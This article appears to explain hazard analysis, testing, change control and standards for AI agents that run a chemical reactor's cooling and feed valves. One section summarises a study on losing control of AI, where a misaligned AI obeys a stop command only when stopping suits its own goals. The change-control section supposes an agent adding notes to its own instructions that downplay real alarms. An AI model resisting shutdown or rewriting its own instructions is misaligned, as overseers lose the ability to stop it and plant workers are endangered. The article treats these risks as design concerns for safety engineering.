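Both temperatures are below the alarm, so the team would probably add no safeguard. The reactor reaches 168 °C only if both deviations happen together. An experienced team might consider that combination, but HAZOP teams mostly take deviations one at a time because the number of combinations grows quickly. A study with 20 parts and 10 deviations for each has 200 deviations but 19,900 pairs. At five minutes each, discussing the single deviations would take about 17 hours and the pairs nearly 1,700.

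Engineers can usually justify leaving pairs of faults out of a hazard analysis, since two independent faults rarely coincide. But the agents' moves are part of normal operation, so they can coincide often. If two agents each spent half their time at their limits, and their timing were unrelated, both would be at their limits a quarter of the time.

### STPA and one missing command

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), Leveson's method of hazard analysis, examines a system's commands instead of its pipes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) summarises it in four steps. First, the team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Second, it draws the control structure, which shows who commands what and what information comes back. Third, it identifies which commands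 could be unsafe. Fourth, it works out why a controller might give those commands or fail to give them.

For the reactor, the loss is a burst vessel that kills people, and the hazardous state is a temperature above 160 °C with the feed still flowing. In the control structure, an operator is above the two agents, which each control one valve and read the same thermometer. Suppose the energy agent has cut the cooling by 10% and the reactor has settled at 159 °C. The throughput agent then raises the feed by 10%, so the energy agent needs to restore normal cooling. An analyst using STPA considers four ways the command to restore cooling could go wrong.

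| Problem with the command | On the reactor |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The agent leaves the cooling cut and the reactor heads for 168 °C |
| Given when it shouldn't be | The agent takes extra water while a neighbouring reactor needs it for its fallback |
| Given at the wrong time | The agent restores the cooling after the alarm has already sounded |
| Lasts for the wrong time | The agent restores the cooling for ten minutes, then cuts it again while the feed is still high |

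For the case in the third row, the heat balance shows that the reactor would go from 159 °C to 160 °C in about 24 minutes with the cooling still cut, so the agent has to act before then.

For the missing command in the first row, the team next looks for causes around the control loop.

| Where the cause lies | What could happen | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's information | The energy agent has an outdated figure for the feed | Send it the measured flow, and restore normal cooling if the signal stops |
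| The agent's way of deciding | Its reward favours saving energy over keeping a margin | Enforce a joint limit on feed and cooling outside both agents |
| The route to the valve | The agent sends the command, but the valve sticks | Compare the command with the measured flow of water |
| The thermometer | It reads 10 °C low | Compare it with a second thermometer |

The joint limit is the one calculated earlier, which allows a cooling cut of only about 2% when the feed is 10% above normal. Analysts can derive it using STPA without understanding the agents, because the limit concerns the reactor and the commands. Barrett and colleagues make the related point that a hazard can arise while every component is working properly.

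Finding every cause is much harder with a learned agent. An engineer can read a conventional controller's program and list the conditions under which it would fail to restore cooling. The team can't make such a list for a learned agent; they can record that the reward might be wrong, but not when this would matter. The remedies outside the agent then have to cover causes nobody has identified.

A plant with agents still needs a HAZOP for the equipment as well as STPA for the commands, and the two teams should compare results. A team studying commands might never ask whether water could flow backwards through a pipe or whether deposits could build up in the jacket. HAZOP's guide words prompt both questions.

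### A study of losing control of AI

Barrett and colleagues, working in an Arcadia Impact programme, adapted STPA to the wider problem of people losing control of AI. They took a simple control loop in which a person supervises a process that contains an AI, and reasoned about how the AI could make each part of the loop fail, without running an experiment. Safety engineers can use their tables to look up possible causes of an unsafe command, and people writing rules for AI can use them to see what a characteristic such as speed might lead to.

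One entry concerns a stop command. An AI whose goals differ from those its designers intended may comply only when stopping doesn't interfere with its own goals. This is a reason for the reactor's stop button to switch the valve's control loop to another mode, which works whatever the agent does, rather than send the agent a request.

They also list differences in speed and knowledge between the person and the AI, and dependence on an AI that has become too valuable to switch off. Such dependence could easily arise in a plant that has reduced its control-room staff.

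The study covers less of the reactor's problem than its title suggests. It covers an operator supervising the agents but not the energy agent's own commands to the cooling valve, because it excludes automated controllers that contain AI. It also excludes interactions between agents. STPA itself does not have these limits, since its diagram can include any number of controllers.

Barrett and colleagues think STPA suits AI partly because engineers already use it for systems that include people, whose reasoning is also hard to inspect. They concede that an AI's speed and capacity for deception may differ in kind from a person's. They didn't compare their framework with alternatives, and they know of no hazard analysis that is guaranteed to find every hazard.

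### How many tests are enough

Hazard analysis produces a list of what the agents must do, and testing has to show how reliably they do it. If an agent fails on a share *p* of upsets, its chance of getting through *n* independent upsets without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers who want 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* choose *n* so that this chance is no more than 5%, which takes roughly 3 ÷ *p* upsets.

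| Claim about the failure rate | Upsets needed with no failures | Upsets needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | About 30 | About 46 |
| Below 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |

Each kind of upset has to appear in the test set about as often as it would on the plant. Suppose 1 real upset in 10 is a blocked cooling jacket, and the agent always mishandles it. If the test set contains no blocked jackets, the agent could pass 3,000 tests and still fail at least 1 time in 10 on the plant.

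At two real upsets a year, collecting 300 would take 150 years, so the tests have to run on a simulator. A small frozen network can run there much faster than real time, but a language model that needs two minutes for each decision can't, because the simulated reactor has to heat up at its natural speed while the model is working. If each upset lasts 40 minutes, 300 of them take a little over 8 days on one simulator and 3,000 take 83 days. The owner could run ten simulators in parallel, but somebody would still have to check that all ten behave like the reactor.

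*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes how physical tests complement simulation. A simulator can run many carefully chosen stress tests, while a few physical tests check its results and may reveal effects that nobody thought to include. The paper cites hardware delays as hard to simulate, and these were among the effects that the delivery robot's fallback failed to handle.

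A pass is also weaker evidence of reliability when the supplier has made repeated attempts. An agent that fails 1 time in 100 has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. If the supplier adjusted and resubmitted it ten times without improving it, the chance that at least one version passed would be about 40%. The approval file therefore needs to record the failed attempts too.

Ladkin (2024) notes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that statistical evaluation of safety-related software is controversial. Software that fails on a particular upset will fail on it every time, so the apparent randomness in test results comes entirely from the choice of tests. A carefully chosen test set seems defensible for claimed failure rates no lower than 1 in 100. As the claimed rate gets lower, the result depends increasingly on upsets so rare that their share of the test set is a guess.

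### What counts as a change

Even thorough testing of an agent covers only the version tested. Conventional plants handle later alterations through management of change, in which the company reviews each alteration before anyone uses it. The proposer describes the change and the reason for it, a team looks for new hazards, and a named manager authorises it. Staff then update the drawings and procedures and train the people affected. The American federal rule on process safety requires written procedures for this, except for a "replacement in kind". For example, fitting an identical cooling valve needs no review, but raising the trip limit from 170 °C to 175 °C does.

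Plants review changes because small alterations cause accidents. In the HSE study of 34 control-system incidents, changes made after commissioning were the primary cause of 20%.

With agents, the first difficulty is noticing that anything has changed.

| Event | Would an ordinary review pick it up? |
|---|---|
| The supplier announces a new version of the model | Yes |
| The supplier updates a hosted model but keeps its name | Not unless the contract requires notice |
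| An overloaded agent switches to another provider's model | No |
| An agent adds to its own instructions or stored notes | No |
| An agent learns from each day's operation | No, because it never stops changing |
| Engineers retrain the energy agent | Yes, but perhaps without the throughput agent |

When an agent rewrites its own instructions, the change should be reviewed even if the model stays the same. For example, after three false alarms in a week, a language-model agent might add a note that "brief rises above 158 °C clear by themselves". If a supervisor wrote the same sentence into the operators' alarm procedure, it would need a review. The agent's note should be reviewed too, because it affects the response to a real cooling failure.

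A reasonable test for a change is whether the alteration could lead to a different command from the same readings. By this test, every event in the table is a change and not a replacement in kind. This holds even when the supplier describes the new model as better in every way, because a model that is better on average can still be worse at handling a blocked jacket.

To apply the test, the owner has to record the approved model's weights, its instructions, the software that runs it, the tools it can use and its permissions, and check regularly that none of them has changed. If the model runs on the plant's own computers, the owner can detect changes with a checksum, as with a safety controller. The owner can't calculate a checksum for a model on a supplier's server and has to rely on the contract. An agent that needs to keep notes could write them to a file that takes effect only after a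 person has approved it.

The work of reviewing updates grows quickly with the number of agents. A plant with ten agents, each updated four times a year, needs 40 reviews a year. Each update also affects the nine pairs that the agent belongs to, so checking the pairs takes another 360 tests a year.

A new version of an agent would need no review if fixed limits confined its commands and the hazard analysis assumed the worst the agent could do inside those limits. Plants already handle setpoints this way. An operator may move a setpoint within its approved range at any time, and the company reviews only a change to the range. But the new version would need review if anything in the safety case relied on the agent behaving well, for example a claim that it causes an upset only once in 10 years.

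Where the safety case does rely on the agent, an update restarts the count of 300 or 3,000 tests. Rerunning the old tests, known as regression testing, is quick and shows whether the update has broken something that used to work. IEC (2026) lists requirements for regression testing among the additions to the next edition of IEC 61508's software part. But if the supplier has trained the agent on the old upsets, they no longer represent what it will meet, so the owner needs a supply of new ones that the supplier never sees.

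A controller that learns continuously can't pass this process. According to the international technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, continuous improvement undermines verification because the controller's behaviour drifts from what engineers tested. The owner can approve a learning agent only by approving the limits around it.

### Usage levels and technology classes

A company seeking approval normally shows that its equipment meets a standard. For AI in safety systems, the main published document is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 of January 2024, which the Indian text reproduces. The report noted that mature functional safety standards did not cover AI and that some explicitly forbade it.

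The technical report classifies AI by technology class and usage level. The technology class depends on how far engineers can develop and check the AI with existing methods, and the usage level depends on what the AI can do to the safety function. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, describe the two ends of the six-level usage scale. At level A1, an AI inside the safety system makes decisions automatically. At level D, the AI is outside the safety function and has no effect on it, so existing risk-reduction measures are sufficient.

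If an AI decided when to close the reactor's feed valve in place of the trip, it would be at A1. The energy agent is harder to place. It is outside the trip, but together with the throughput agent it can bring the reactor within 2 °C of the trip temperature. The earlier scheme excludes from D any AI that changes how often the safety function has to act, so the energy agent can't be at D.

Flehmig and colleagues claim level D for their own system, which helps operators respond to hydrogen leaks during ship refuelling. A set of neural networks estimates the size of a leak, and another model forecasts how the gas will spread and estimates the forecast's uncertainty. Operators can then act before the gas becomes flammable. If they don't, a conventional controller shuts down the transfer, regardless of the AI's forecast.

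The separation is sound, but the claim to level D is debatable because the system does affect how often the emergency shutdown has to act. Its purpose is to help operators avoid the shutdown, but if it persuaded them to wait when they would otherwise have closed the valve, the shutdown would have to act more often. The design also lets the AI and the shutdown share the same sensors, so a faulty sensor could both mislead the operators and disable the shutdown. So far the researchers have tested the forecasts only on data from hydrogen releases in a long channel, not on a ship.

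*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, by KAN (a German commission for workplace safety in standards), reports that the technology classes are also disputed, because they depend only on whether the AI complies with functional safety standards, which had not yet addressed AI. KAN also points out that the usage levels ignore the risk of the whole system, so an AI can be rated A1 on both a laboratory heater and a reactor that could kill people.

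Ladkin doubts that the technical report fits AI controllers. The report describes an AI as a model that holds knowledge and an ordinary algorithm that queries it, for instance to make a prediction. His counterexample is a set of NASA test flights in the early 2000s, in which a neural network adjusted the controls of a modified F-15 so that the pilot could fly it normally after it lost some control surfaces. The network's output was a command to the aircraft, and the network could also keep learning in flight. On this view, the report's description fits a network that estimates the reactor's temperature better than it fits an agent that moves the reactor's valves. His argument relies heavily on the output being a prediction, though, and he acknowledges that the technical report gives prediction only as an example.

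### Several agents in one technical report

The technical report recommends ways of arranging AI components, of which Egawa and Mariani summarise three: a conventional backup, a supervisor that keeps the AI within limits, and several AI models whose outputs a voter combines. They present voting as the option when neither a backup nor suitable limits exist. To make the models less likely to share mistakes, a company can use different teams, training data, hardware, sensors and ways of posing the problem.

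That advice concerns models doing the same job, such as the two AI checkers, and doesn't help with a throughput agent and an energy agent that do different jobs and interfere with each other through the reactor. No heading in the technical report's table of contents covers agents that interact this way.

The technical report's definitions would allow an assessor to treat both agents and the reactor as one system. The report adopts a definition of a system as an arrangement of parts that together show a behaviour "that the individual constituents do not". The reactor at 168 °C is an example. The assessor could therefore apply the existing advice to the whole system, but would have no specific method for doing so.

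### The standards in preparation

TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements, so nobody can certify an AI against it. Ladkin adds that courts may still treat such a document as a guide to good professional practice. After an accident, a company that ignored it might have to explain why.

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to supply the requirements. ISO/IEC registered its first part as a project in May 2024. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives that part's scope as AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI, and AI that helps to develop safety functions. The second category includes the example reactor, where a conventional trip protects against the agents' actions. Companies are supposed to use the series alongside existing functional safety standards, not in place of them. According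 to BSI, the series applies to all types of AI unless it states otherwise, and covers machine learning in particular detail.

According to Flehmig and colleagues, the series was still a committee draft in October 2026. They found no standard on putting AI into safety-critical systems.

Voting on the general and software parts of the next edition of IEC 61508 is due to finish in November. According to IEC's summary, the general part adds material on AI, human factors and security, but the accompanying requirements are limited to hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance. The general part also sets new requirements for the independence of the people who check a safety system, which would matter if a supplier offered its own tests of an agent as proof of safety.

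The drafts left some doubt about which AI the standard covers. The general part's scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* covers AI only up to class II. The software part's scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3* also names class III, for which there are no adequate methods, but the sentence that names it seems to be missing some words. The final text may well have corrected this.

Sales literature could also cause confusion, because a note in the draft of the general part allows companies to apply safety integrity levels (SILs) to hardware that runs AI of any class, including class III. A supplier could then accurately advertise a computer as SIL 2 even though no SIL applies to the neural network it runs.

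The published scopes and summaries of TS 22440 and IEC 61508 don't mention interacting agents. Plants like the example reactor also follow IEC 61511, a separate standard, so changes to IEC 61508 won't automatically apply to them.

### Approving the limits instead of the agents

Without a standard to certify against, the owner could try to get approval by relying on the agents as little as possible. Government agencies and industry largely agree that the safety system should not depend on them. CISA and its partners say that companies "almost certainly should not" use AI such as language models to make safety decisions. Beneke, whose company sells industrial agents, would also leave the final veto to the safety system. For ordinary control, the agencies prefer to keep a person in the loop, while Beneke would rely on fixed bounds.

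Physical limits are the easiest to approve. The technical report repeats IEC 61508's order of preference, which puts safe design first, then protective devices, then instructions to users. On the reactor, mechanical stops could prevent the feed from exceeding 110% of normal and the cooling from falling below 98%. With both at their stops, the reactor would settle just below 160 °C, whichever version of the agents was running. The company could then accept most updates with a light review, but the energy agent could save only a fifth of what it was designed to save.

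An owner who wants the full savings has to make some claim about how often the agents cause upsets, though it can be modest. Suppose the calculation allows the agents one upset a year as serious as a loss of cooling, on top of the original 0.1 a year from other faults. If the operator, trip and relief valve keep their usual credit, the rupture frequency is 1.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1.1 in 100,000 a year, slightly above the target of 1 in 100,000. Testing the trip every six months instead of every year would halve its chance of failure and reduce the rupture frequency to about 0.55 in 100,000 a year.

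To support a rate of at most one upset a year with 95% confidence, the agents would have to run without an upset for three years, or for one year on three similar reactors. That is far easier than the 30 years needed for the original rate of 0.1 a year, and a company with several reactors could do it. However, it would have to freeze both agents for the whole period. If a supplier updated its model every six months, each update would restart the count, and a single reactor would never reach three years.

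The owner also has to operate the agents while the evidence builds up. One option is to limit them at first to moves of no more than 2%, which could take the reactor only to about 153 °C, and then widen the range in stages. But a clean record at 2% is weak evidence about moves of 10%, so the count would start again at every stage.
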